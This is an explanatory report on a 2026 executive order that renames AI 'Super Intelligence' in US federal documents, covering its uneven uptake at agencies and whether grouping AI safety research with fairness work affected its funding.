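On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" on their websites and in their reports and other documents. The new term covers exactly what the old one did. A law firm's summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, notes that existing grants and contracts do not change and that only Congress can change the definitions in federal law.

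Little has changed so far. NSF's page still lists the AI institutes, and its button for finding "funding in SI" runs a search for "artificial intelligence". In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found a similar mixture of terms at the Department of Energy. The department announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects in one group still have "AI" in their descriptions.

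A legal definition, which would come later, could matter more. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft one. The law firm expects the review to cover the statutes that authorize AI research at NSF and the Department of Energy, and standards work at NIST. If Congress adopted a definition limited to highly capable systems, programs for advanced AI could gain and programs for narrow AI could lose. That is speculation, and at least one member of Congress, Ted Lieu, has predicted that Congress won't use the new term for AI in general.

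For now the order mainly makes counting harder. A search for grants that mention "artificial intelligence" will miss some new ones. Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human abilities, so the word used to be a fairly good sign that a document was about advanced AI, but in a federal document it can now refer to, for example, an app that identifies crop pests.

### Has being grouped with fairness hurt technical safety work?

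Officials who disliked fairness research may have seen "AI safety" in the same programs, taken both for parts of one political project and got rid of them together. The NIST instructions fit this explanation well. But safety also had its own opponents, since many people in the new administration associated it with regulation that would slow American companies down. NIST might have dropped the term even if fairness and safety had never been in the same program.

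A second possibility is that separating technical work from topics such as bias and fairness protects it. The British institute dropped its work on bias and kept alignment. AI Forge, the 2026 program from NSF and DARPA, covers neither fairness nor privacy. However, both programs also have a new emphasis on security, which could explain their survival just as well as the omission of those topics.

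A broad label may instead protect narrow work by giving it more supporters and making it harder to single out. NSF's large program on security, privacy and trust is still open, which is consistent with this. But a broad label gives little protection against a search of project descriptions, as the mint plant example shows. The NIST consortium example suggests that a bland name may protect research better than either "safety" or "fairness".

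None of these stories is backed by funding data. Someone could test them by comparing cancellation rates for robustness grants from programs with "trustworthy" or "safe" in their names and similar grants from general computer science programs. Suppose NSF had canceled 6 of 60 grants (10%) in the first group and 4 of 100 (4%) in the second. That difference would hint that the label made cancellation more likely, provided that abstracts in both groups used the flagged words about equally often.
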